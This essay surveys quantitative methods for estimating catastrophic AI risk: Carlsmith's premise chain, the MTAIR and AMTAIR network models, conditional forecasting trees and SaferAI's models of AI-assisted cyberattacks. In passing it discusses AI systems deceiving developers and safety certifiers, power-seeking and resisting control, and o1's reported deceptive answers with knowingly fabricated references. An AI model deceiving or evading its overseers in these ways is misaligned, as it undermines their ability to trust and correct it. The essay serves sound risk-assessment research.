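A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* takes the objection further, expecting that asking security experts directly about the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks would give better estimates than asking about each technique an attacker might use. The reader may be right, but a direct answer gives other people very little to dispute.

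The superforecasters' answers to the separate premises are much more informative than their 1 percent. They gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21. Given those three, they gave the last three a joint probability of 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25. The fifth premise accounts for more of this second gap than any other. Replacing only their estimate for it with Carlsmith's 40 percent would raise the product of their six estimates from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people could stop a very damaging failure from getting worse, and much less about whether anyone will build dangerous systems.

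Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards the superforecasters' because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record matters less.

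### Mapping the disagreements

While Carlsmith's argument follows one route to catastrophe, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to cover the whole debate. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced the project as an attempt to map how the main hypotheses and cruxes affect one another, and then to turn the map into software that could take probabilities. The team extended a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published arguments and comments from other researchers, and summarized its work in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

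The map links disputed hypotheses to proposals for safety research or governance, and links both to catastrophe scenarios. In one group of scenarios, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In another, humans lose control gradually, which can happen without anyone gaining such an advantage.

One path through the map starts with a dispute about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with its own aims. If it does, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. People also disagree about whether either is feasible, and the answer affects how quickly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about that chance can trace the path back and may find that their disagreement starts with whether AI will act as an agent.

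An arrow on the map means that information about one claim should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, the map includes analogies with human evolution, which people use as evidence about how fast AI might advance. Persuading everyone that these analogies are poor would change their forecasts but not the speed of AI progress. An analyst therefore has to check which arrows represent causes before using the map to test a policy as an intervention.

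In 2021 the quantitative work was still mostly planned. The team intended to collect probabilities from experts and use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate when advanced AI would arrive, how likely each catastrophe was and how well different safety approaches would work. The 2022 report describes software that can incorporate such probabilities. Without them, the map shows what people disagree about but not which disagreements affect the outcome most.

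### Replacing six numbers with six distributions

In 2023, members of MTAIR published a quantified model based on Carlsmith's six premises rather than on the full map. They built it in Analytica, a program for drawing networks of variables and calculating with uncertain values. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders and compare the result with answers from reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer. The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15 percent, but their estimates differed very widely.

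The team replaced each premise's single value with a distribution representing how much experts disagreed. For each premise, it converted the reviewers' probabilities into log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fitted a normal distribution to them. The program then ran a Monte Carlo simulation using the six distributions.

Adding this uncertainty lowers the median risk but hardly changes the mean. With Carlsmith's figures and no spread, the risk is 5 percent. As the spread increases, the median falls to about 0.75 percent. An essay by the pseudonymous writer Froolow had already found this fall in the median and concluded that standard estimates were too high. The MTAIR team disagreed, because someone making a decision needs the mean rather than the median.

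A simpler case shows why the mean and median of a product can differ. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is either 20 or 80 percent, with equal chances and independently of the others. The average for each is 50 percent, so the mean product is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6 percent. The median product, with three low values and three high ones, is only 0.4 percent. The mean is higher because of a few runs in which nearly every value is high, and someone facing the risk has to count those runs too.

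If the argument is reversed so that survival requires six things to go right, adding uncertainty creates the opposite illusion. It lowers the median chance of survival, so the world seems more dangerous. Which version fits better is partly a question of fact. Nate Soares, a critic of Carlsmith's framing, argues that many groups may build advanced AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so survival needs a lot to go right. However, people have often survived earlier dangers without a plan that had to succeed at every step. The team thought analysts should compare models of both kinds, but so far it had only a model of Carlsmith's argument.

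The independence assumption matters much more than the choice between mean and median. Carlsmith's chain doesn't itself treat the premises as independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. Independence entered when the Analytica model drew the six values separately. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is positive if the two tend to be high together. The model sets it to zero, and the team concedes that this is probably wrong. In the simple case above, suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes all six values 80 percent or all six 20 percent. Each premise still averages 50 percent, but the mean product is now 13.1 percent instead of 1.6.

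Drawing each answer separately may also explain why the fitted distribution implies that half of all experts would put the risk below 1 percent, although the median among the actual reviewers was 9.15 percent. A simulated expert can take an optimist's answer to one question and a pessimist's to the next, while real people are probably more consistent. A single very low answer is enough to make the product of the answers tiny.

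The model also lets users include the outside view, meaning evidence from comparable cases rather than the details of the argument. Users judge, for instance, how reliable past predictions of catastrophe or transformative technology have been, then choose how much weight to give this evidence. If the premises imply 9 percent, the outside view implies 1 percent and the premises count three times as much, the weighted average is 7 percent. With equal weights, which participants at a workshop on the model preferred, it is 5 percent. The model makes the choice of weights visible, but it can't determine which comparisons are apt.

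The workshop was more useful for finding problems with the premises. Participants discussed ways AI might take over, and some didn't fit the fourth premise, which requires a trillion dollars of visible damage. A system that gains power through legitimate business or quiet manipulation might never do that much damage along the way. The third premise also covers very different situations. Even if safe systems are much harder to build, careful developers might have built some that help defend against unsafe ones, so participants proposed splitting the premise in two. Adjusting the sliders would not have revealed either problem, because both concern what the premises leave out.

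### Extracting a network with a language model

Building such a model by hand is slow. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a tool that uses a language model to do much of the work. AMTAIR first extracts the claims and the arrows between them, which a person can check, and only then obtains probabilities.

Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* gives a short example of the first step. The passage says that developing human-level AI will probably lead to rapid self-improvement. This could produce systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves, and unless someone has solved alignment, such behaviour threatens humanity. The extracted structure is

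AI development → rapid self-improvement → power-seeking → existential risk

The order in the diagram is right, but alignment is missing. In the passage, the danger depends on alignment, which is also the only factor there that safety research might change. A person reviewing the diagram before the second step could add it back, which is a good reason for having two steps.

In the second step, a program turns the diagram into questions, and the language model answers them from the text or supplies its own estimates. In an example on the same topic, the probability of existential risk is 0.65 with power-seeking, 0.001 without it, and 0.10 overall. These figures are consistent if the probability of power-seeking is about 0.15, since 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.85 × 0.001 is roughly 0.10.

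Meyer's first full test was the wet-grass example. Its source text has three sentences: rain wets the grass, the sprinkler wets it too, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The tool produced a complete set of probability tables from this text, including a 20 percent chance of rain and a 1 percent chance that the sprinkler runs when it rains. But the text gives no figure for rain, and "usually" doesn't imply 99 times in 100. Both figures are the standard textbook values, which a language model is likely to have seen many times. The test therefore shows that the software works from end to end, but not that the tool can extract probabilities from prose.

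Carlsmith's report was much harder to convert. The extracted network has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and the program generated over a hundred questions about it. Some are redundant, because the program asks for the probability that a claim is false as well as the probability that it is true. But Carlsmith's main argument has only six probabilities, so the language model had to supply many of the rest. The tool can also fill in a missing number with the least informative value, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no claim. That value greatly overstates the probability of a rare disaster, although Meyer calls such estimates conservative.

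The published numbers are also inconsistent. The network gives catastrophe an overall probability of 0.05, with a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment occurs and zero otherwise. But disempowerment has a probability of 0.208, which implies a probability of catastrophe of about 0.20, four times the stated figure. The 0.208 probably comes from the wrong step of Carlsmith's running product, where it is the probability of the first three premises. The figure for disempowerment should be 0.054.

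The wet-grass output has a similar fault. Its tables imply that the sprinkler runs 32 percent of the time and the grass is wet 45 percent of the time, but the two printed totals are swapped. Meyer reports that the probabilities are coherent because each pair adds up to 1. That check misses inconsistencies between tables, which a program could find with simple multiplication. These errors matter to users because the display labels each claim with its stated total.

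### Testing a policy on the extracted network

Meyer uses the Carlsmith network to illustrate how an analyst might assess a law that requires safety certification before deployment. The baseline is a 70 percent chance that developers deploy a misaligned system. Certification, a soft intervention, lowers this to between 10 and 20 percent, assuming it would be 80 to 90 percent effective. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

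The arithmetic is reasonable. If the risk falls in proportion to deployment, the new figure should be between 0.7 and 1.4 percent. The inputs are much weaker. Meyer attributes the 70 percent to Carlsmith, but it isn't one of Carlsmith's six probabilities. It matches the overall chance of deployment in the extracted network, so the language model may well have supplied it. The effectiveness figure is a guess based on regulation in other fields.

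The extracted network also gives a reason to doubt the result. In the network, deployment has two causes, the incentives to build APS systems and deception by the AI. When incentives are strong, developers deploy with a probability of 0.75 if the system doesn't deceive them and 0.90 if it does. A system that can deceive its developers may also deceive the people who certify it. Suppose certification cuts the probability of deployment to 0.10 for systems that don't deceive but only to 0.60 for those that do, and half of misaligned systems are deceptive. Their probability of deployment then falls from 0.825 to 0.35, and the risk from 5 to 2.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but the diagram makes it easier to notice the question of whether certification works less well on deceptive systems, which a single effectiveness figure for all systems hides.

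Meyer also proposes running the same policy through networks extracted from different authors' arguments. A law that reduces risk in all of them would be a safer choice than one that works only if Carlsmith is right. This is close to testing a plan in several scenarios, with each author's view of the world as a scenario, and is probably the best reason to make extraction fast.

### How far Meyer checked the tool

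Meyer's clearest check compared AMTAIR with extraction by hand. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, whom the thesis describes as experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, worked separately on a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost completely on the main claims and arrows. Their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for instance on how likely nuclear conflict is if AI has compromised political decision-making. Each of them took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes.

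Agreement between two readers shows that people can recover the structure of an argument, but not that the tool can. Meyer reports that AMTAIR found the same core relationships in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings, but gives no score for either. Falling within that range isn't a demanding test, because there were only two readers and their probabilities could differ by 30 points.

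In the proposed fuller validation, five to ten experts would extract arguments independently. Researchers would then measure how many changes it takes to turn one diagram into another, how far the probabilities diverge and whether different extractions lead to different policy advice. The results summary describes what such a study "would likely reveal". Meyer suggests that 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy would be enough for the tool to be useful, but nobody has measured whether it reaches that target.

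The section "Red-Teaming Results" in Meyer's chapter *Discussion* also lists proposed tests rather than results. Meyer suggests trying to break the tool with texts that contradict themselves, argue in circles or imply false causes, and checking for weaknesses such as giving too much weight to whatever comes early in a document. Meyer states that early results suggest formal models outperform intuitive reasoning about complex risks, but presents no comparison that would support this.

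### False precision and missing feedback

The 30-point gap between the two readers lends some support to the objection that exact probabilities for unprecedented events create false confidence. Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could assign anything from 0.4 to 0.7 to a claim that AI "may" have some effect. Multiplying two such links in a row gives anything from 0.16 to 0.49. Reporting a 0.208 probability of humanity's disempowerment suggests a precision that neither the author nor the method has.

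Meyer replies that every figure is conditional on stated assumptions, that the tool can use ranges, and that sensitivity analysis shows where precision matters. Often an analyst needs to know only whether a value is nearer 0.1 or 0.9. Carlsmith makes the related point that a phrase such as "significant risk" is vaguer than a number and harder to dispute. These replies are convincing when the analyst reports the ranges, but less so for a single figure such as 1.2 percent, which people will quote without its assumptions.

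The network can also wrongly treat variables as independent when their common cause is missing. For example, the culture of AI research might affect both how fast capabilities advance and how much companies spend on safety. If the text never mentions it, the extracted network will probably leave it out. Meyer suggests adding such causes as extra variables, calculating how far the answer could move under different correlations, or building several versions of the network. These are sensible suggestions, but they all require a person who suspects what is missing.

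The lack of feedback is harder to fix within a network. Carlsmith expects early accidents to serve as warnings, and much of his doubt about the fourth premise depends on how people respond to them. His 65 percent is a single number covering all those responses. The certification example is simplified in a similar way, since it assumes that developers do nothing new once the law is in force.

Meyer accepts that networks leave out feedback loops and the responses of institutions. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer calls AMTAIR one lens among several and says that agent-based models and scenario planning can capture properties that networks miss. The thesis doesn't combine these methods with AMTAIR. In the certification example, a simulation of developers and inspectors could at least replace the assumed 80 to 90 percent effectiveness with a figure that allows for evasion, though that figure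 would still depend on how the modeller expected developers to behave.

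## Conditional forecasts that link arguments to warning signs

Carlsmith's argument runs to 2070, and an official who accepts it still has to work out what to watch for before then. Conditional trees are one way to find possible warning signs. A forecaster starts with a final outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and estimates its probability. The forecaster then names an event that might happen by an earlier date, estimates how likely it is, and gives the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The forecaster can then add later events to either branch.

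These numbers have to fit together. If U is the final outcome and c the earlier event,

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of a particular warning sign at 20 percent, and would raise the first figure to 30 percent if the sign appeared. The formula then requires the forecaster to lower the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent if the sign doesn't appear.

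### How much a warning sign tells a forecaster

In this example the forecast has a 20 percent chance of rising by 20 points and an 80 percent chance of falling by 5. Those moves average out to zero, as they always must, so a useful score has to count both directions as positive. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a forecast that moves from q to p it is

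D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The move from 10 to 30 percent scores 0.154 and the move from 10 to 5 percent scores 0.017. Their average, weighted by the chance of each move, is 0.044. McCaslin and colleagues then divide this average by the maximum, which is the expected score for finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Here the maximum is 0.325, so the sign is worth about 14 percent of it.

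Dramatic events often score low on this measure. An event that would raise the forecast to 90 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening scores 5.5 percent of the maximum. The study's interviewers found that experts tended to propose such events.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023, starting with interviews of 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers found the specialists through funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 percent. In about an hour, each interviewee tried to name events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change their forecast a lot. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected rapid progress found these too late and could choose their own. The researchers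 offered $1,000 for any question that turned out to be among the best.

Question writers then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with definite tests. One expert had worried that AI would lock large numbers of people out of some important part of life and that the response would be feeble. The resulting question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done at least one of five things, such as denying 1 percent of the population access to their assets for a year or keeping 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It leaves out the expert's worry about a feeble response.

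Eight superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, gave one-minute judgments on the questions. They later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts, with an average of 17 percent, each answered a random few from that list, so every question they saw had only four to six expert answers. These are the scores for some of the most informative events, as percentages of the maximum:

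| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3 | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
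| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| High AI investment with poor safety indicators by 2070 | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| No human-level AI that passes tests of alignment by 2070 | 0.4 | 14.7 |

Both groups found concrete harms informative, but the experts gave much more weight to alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. On average, if nobody had built an aligned human-level system by 2070, the experts would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system as a sign that nobody had built human-level AI at all. If a government adopted this event as a warning sign, its advisers would disagree about whether it meant higher or lower risk.

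The rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave the lockout a 0.5 percent chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened, which scored 25 percent of the maximum. The other seven thought the event much more likely but on average wouldn't have changed their forecasts, and their scores averaged only about 0.5 percent. No two questions' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount in either group. The revenue question came third overall in the longer round, although every superforecaster had given it a score of zero in the one-minute round.

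### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters score ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

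Although the ratio was nine, the new 2030 questions averaged only 1.2 percent of the maximum, so a superforecaster who learned the answer to a typical one would remain almost as unsure about extinction as before. The ratio also depends partly on one person's unusual answer about the lockout. With only the other seven people's answers to that question, the ratio would have been roughly six.

The comparison was also uneven. The superforecasters' own quick judgments had helped select the new questions, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platform users often forecast things because they find them interesting in themselves. The experts scored only two of the platform questions, and one of those, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, ranked third of the thirteen questions they saw. Asking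 people what would change their minds probably finds better warning signs than looking at which questions are popular, but with only eight raters it is uncertain how much better.

The filtering may also have discarded good questions. At that stage, colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views ranked questions on their behalf, and for the 2030 questions these rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' later scores. A question about AI buying goods autonomously, drawn at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the 2030 questions when the experts scored them.

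### Why the experts' branches don't add up

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* transcribes the numbers on the experts' published diagram. For the lockout, the experts gave a 37 percent chance that it would happen, with extinction at 31.6 percent if it did and 14.3 percent if it didn't. The formula then gives

0.37 × 31.6 + 0.63 × 14.3 = 20.7 percent

but the stated baseline is 17 percent. The diagram's other two events imply 17.5 percent for the power-seeking shutdown and 18.9 percent for the absence of aligned AI.

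The gap comes from how the researchers combined the answers. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, McCaslin and colleagues took the whole group's average of 17 percent and multiplied it by the average relative change among those who had answered each question. That can break the formula even if every individual obeys it. Take two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of event | Extinction risk now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
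|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 16% | 2.7% |
| Second | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each row is consistent. The two people's average risk is 17 percent, and their average chance of the event is 40 percent. If the event happens, the first person's risk is multiplied by 4 and the second's by 1, an average of 2.5. If it doesn't, the multipliers are 0.67 and 1, an average of 0.83. Applying those averages to 17 percent gives a risk of 42.5 percent with the event and 14.2 percent without it, which together imply an overall risk of 25.5 percent.

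The published figures therefore contain no misprint, but a modeller shouldn't copy them into a Bayesian network. It is safer to go back to the individual answers, average each person's probability for every complete path through the tree, and calculate the branches from those averages. The results always satisfy the formula, but the baseline would be the average for the five experts who answered the lockout question, which may not be 17 percent.

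### Trees compared with full networks

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. Its main advantage is that people can learn it quickly, and the interviewees needed about ten minutes. Answering consistently was harder. Many forecasters at first gave numbers implying that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone.

Trees take a lot of work when several events matter at once. Seven of the eight superforecasters judged all 16 combinations of four events for their tree: the lockout, the cheap pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking shutdown. By then their combined estimate of extinction risk had risen from 0.25 percent to 0.94 percent, largely because two people had revised their forecasts. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Ten events would have required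 1,024 combinations. A network can use far fewer numbers when each event has only a few direct causes, but someone has to decide which causes those are.

In 2022, Ross Gruetzemacher compared trees and networks for use in forecasting tournaments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* summarises him as finding that trees are simpler, while networks represent the dependencies between events more fully. His diagram shows a process that uses both. The analyst starts with a network, removes the least relevant variables and turns the most important ones into short trees, then expands the best tree into a network with more context. In the example, trade between the US and China affects whether they cooperate on AI alignment, which affects whether anyone solves the problem. A forecaster could not enter the effects of a trade war in a tree with only the last two events.

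Bayesian networks can also keep separate forecasts consistent. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy) proposes using them to constrain the probabilities of related questions. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) applies the idea to geopolitics. Many geopolitical questions resolve soon enough for researchers to score the forecasts, which is not yet possible for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

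Neither format helps much if people think about different variables. A forum essay, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests borrowing someone else's set of events and filling in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. This at least shows whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events belong in the model.

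### From warning signs to decisions

Scenario planners need signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance because they show which scenario is unfolding. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to attach a cluster of forecasting questions to each imagined future. Planners could then follow the forecasts to see early which future was becoming more likely, and would not have to prepare equally for all of them.

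Sarma and colleagues want governments to go further and set triggers, which are signposts that force planners to reassess. Their examples include AI that completes multi-week software projects without human help and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios that assume slow progress. The right evidence depends on the decision. Governments should adjust security measures when new capabilities change existing risks, for instance by favouring attackers over defenders, but they can base help for workers on observed job losses. They should continue investing in innovation whatever the timeline. If transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, yearly reviews will be too slow.

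The information score alone can't identify good triggers, because it measures changes in belief and ignores whether a decision would change. The testing law, for example, is worth having only when the chance of fast progress exceeds 10 percent. Suppose that chance is 40 percent, and a signpost would raise it to 60 percent by appearing or lower it to 35 percent by not appearing. The government should pass the law either way. Now suppose the chance is 5 percent, and a signpost with a 20 percent chance of appearing would raise it to 17 percent or lower it to 2 percent. The government should then pass the law only if the signpost appears, so it is worth waiting to find out, provided the law can still take effect in time.

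The policy-conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues ask for, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, need careful wording. A forecaster might put the chance of a serious incident at 12 percent if a testing law passes and 9 percent if it doesn't, because legislatures tend to pass such laws after a scare. The law could still reduce the risk, since observing that a law has passed is different from intervening to pass it. Conditional trees don't show which links are causal, because McCaslin and colleagues allowed links that weren't. Forecasters should be asked what would happen if the government passed or rejected the law in otherwise identical circumstances.

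### Which signs have appeared

At least one event from the study has probably occurred already. The superforecasters gave a 32 percent chance, and the experts 66 percent, that a question about deceptive AI would resolve positively by 2030. The question's short summary describes a costly incident, but under the full text it also resolves positively if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI published such a report in September 2024, when it disclosed in the documentation for its o1 models that a monitor had flagged about 0.8 percent of o1-preview's responses as deceptive. Some of these responses included references that the model had knowingly made up. The expert who proposed the event had something much more serious in mind, namely harmful or deceptive behaviour in a deployed system that an investigation found was no mistake.

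The superforecasters had expected this event to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2 on average. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once questions resolve, to see whether their estimates changed as they had predicted. There seems little reason to wait until 2030 to ask them about this one.

The power-seeking question is harder to judge. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it has, for example, hacked something or resisted their control. It's unclear from the wording whether a temporary stop counts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened this question and three other indicators to the public, and a later screenshot in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* shows forecasters giving it a 95 percent chance by 2050. At that level, the event has almost no value as a warning, and only its absence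 could be a large surprise. By the formula, the occurrence of an event with a 95 percent chance can't multiply the risk by more than 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

There is no public sign of a lockout on the scale the study specified, and the revenue question needs data up to 2030. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, still well short of the several weeks in one of RAND's triggers. Outsiders can't easily tell how close the other trigger is, because laboratories have no standard measure of how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track this but expect them to hesitate to share the figures for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

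## Scenarios turned into simulated risk estimates in SaferAI's cyber models

A conditional tree gives the probability of a disaster but not the amount of harm, and deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release requires both. Cybercrime is a sensible place to try estimating both, because it is common, its damage can be measured in dollars, and companies and police forces record at least some of it. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each of which turns a written scenario into a distribution of yearly losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the six steps of the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them and reports the results.

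### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The team began by choosing scenarios. It combined types of attacker, target and method into hundreds of possibilities and kept nine, ranging from an amateur committing invoice fraud to a state agency stealing defence secrets. It favoured attacks that have been common, dropped unrealistic pairings such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

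In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages, and the model treats every one as necessary, so it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of success. As in Carlsmith's chain, each stage's probability is conditional on the previous stage succeeding.

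The third step is to estimate a baseline, meaning the loss in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. One scenario is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its files and demand payment. From security firms' surveys, police reports and past incidents, the team estimated that ten criminal groups of this type each make 200 attempts a year. The stages have probabilities of between 50 and about 90 percent, which multiply to 6.4 percent, and a success does about $0.8 million of damage. The baseline is therefore

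10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

These figures involve a lot of guesswork. In one survey, companies of this size paid an average ransom of $106,000. The team treated that as a median, multiplied it by about five to get a mean of $550,000, and assumed that 30 percent of victims pay, for an expected ransom of $165,000 per attack. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom is only about $32,000. This matters little because most of the damage is the cost of recovery, and the total per attack would fall by only a sixth.

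The team also checked whether the baseline was plausible overall. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime earned as much as the modelled groups, ransom payments worldwide would be about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. This supports the baseline's order of magnitude, though errors in separate factors could cancel out. In another check, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with their explanations, and sent the full set for review to a security expert, who objected to all three.

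The fourth step is to choose measures of AI ability as proxies for how much AI would help attackers. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI linked each factor in the model to one of the two, and the fit is sometimes poor. For example, the size of the ransom is linked to Cybench, although Murray and colleagues suspect it has little to do with either benchmark.

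### Nine experts and two rounds of estimates

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from experts. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, see and discuss one another's reasoning, and then estimate again. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had tried this earlier with one benchmark and one factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The small-company ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to answer 50 questions.

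In a typical question, the expert supposes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, then estimates how likely attackers with full use of that system would be to get through a given stage. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. Superforecasters moderated the discussion between the two rounds.

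The experts disagreed on some key points in discussion. Some expected AI to bring in many new attackers by lowering the skill required. Others replied that newcomers mainly lack money, reputation and acceptance by established criminal groups, and that an AI system that writes good code doesn't provide these. The experts also disagreed about whether such a system would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

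The answers varied in quality. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues expected experts whose estimates were far from the group's to give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

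A reader suggested that asking security experts directly about total harm would work better than breaking the risk down. SaferAI's researchers replied in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and would imagine quite different attacks if asked a broad one. But the methodology paper acknowledges that a detailed breakdown will miss some ways an attack could succeed that an expert's overall judgement might have covered.

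### Pooling experts without losing their disagreement

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Here is a simplified case with two experts and invented numbers, which leaves out the ranges:

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success | Damage | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
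| Baseline | 20 | 50 | 4% | $100,000 | $4 million |
| First expert, with AI | 20 | 60 | 5% | $100,000 | $6 million |
| Second expert, with AI | 40 | 150 | 10% | $200,000 | $120 million |

Half the runs give $6 million and half give $120 million, so the mean is $63 million and the distribution shows that the two experts disagree. If the analyst had averaged each factor first, the inputs would have been 30 attackers, 105 attempts, 7.5 percent and $150,000, giving about $35 million, which neither expert believes.

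If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would also be $35 million, but only one run in 16 would reach $120 million. The second expert gives higher estimates for all four factors, and drawing separately removes that correlation. The MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument had this problem.

Pooling gives both experts equal weight and doesn't show which one is right. Nearly all of the $63 million comes from the second. The simulation also treats the factors as independent within each expert's answers, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier. SaferAI's researchers say they could model such links with copulas, functions that describe how variables move together, but the experts would then have to estimate even more numbers.

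### Language models as extra estimators

Because a full elicitation takes weeks of experts' time, SaferAI ran it with people for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, it prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. The team used a single round of estimates because a second had not noticeably improved them in early trials. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

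*Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. Language models may have learned enough from research papers, threat reports and technical documentation to give useful probabilities. They are also cheap enough for analysts to estimate far more risks than human panels could.

For ransomware attacks on small companies, SaferAI had estimates from both human experts and a language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half as high, the total is an eighth as high. The experts' estimates therefore implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

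The language model's estimates also varied less. The human experts' distributions developed longer upper tails as the hypothetical AI improved, while the language model's showed no clear pattern. The language model sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable system, even though, according to the prompt, that system could also solve all the easier tasks.

Nobody knows which set of estimates is more accurate. The low variation could reflect real agreement, or it could arise because the same model played all five specialists. In an earlier test, the language model's reasoning and trends closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. The model was also partly evaluating itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score set the level for "current AI".

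### Seven scenarios out of nine

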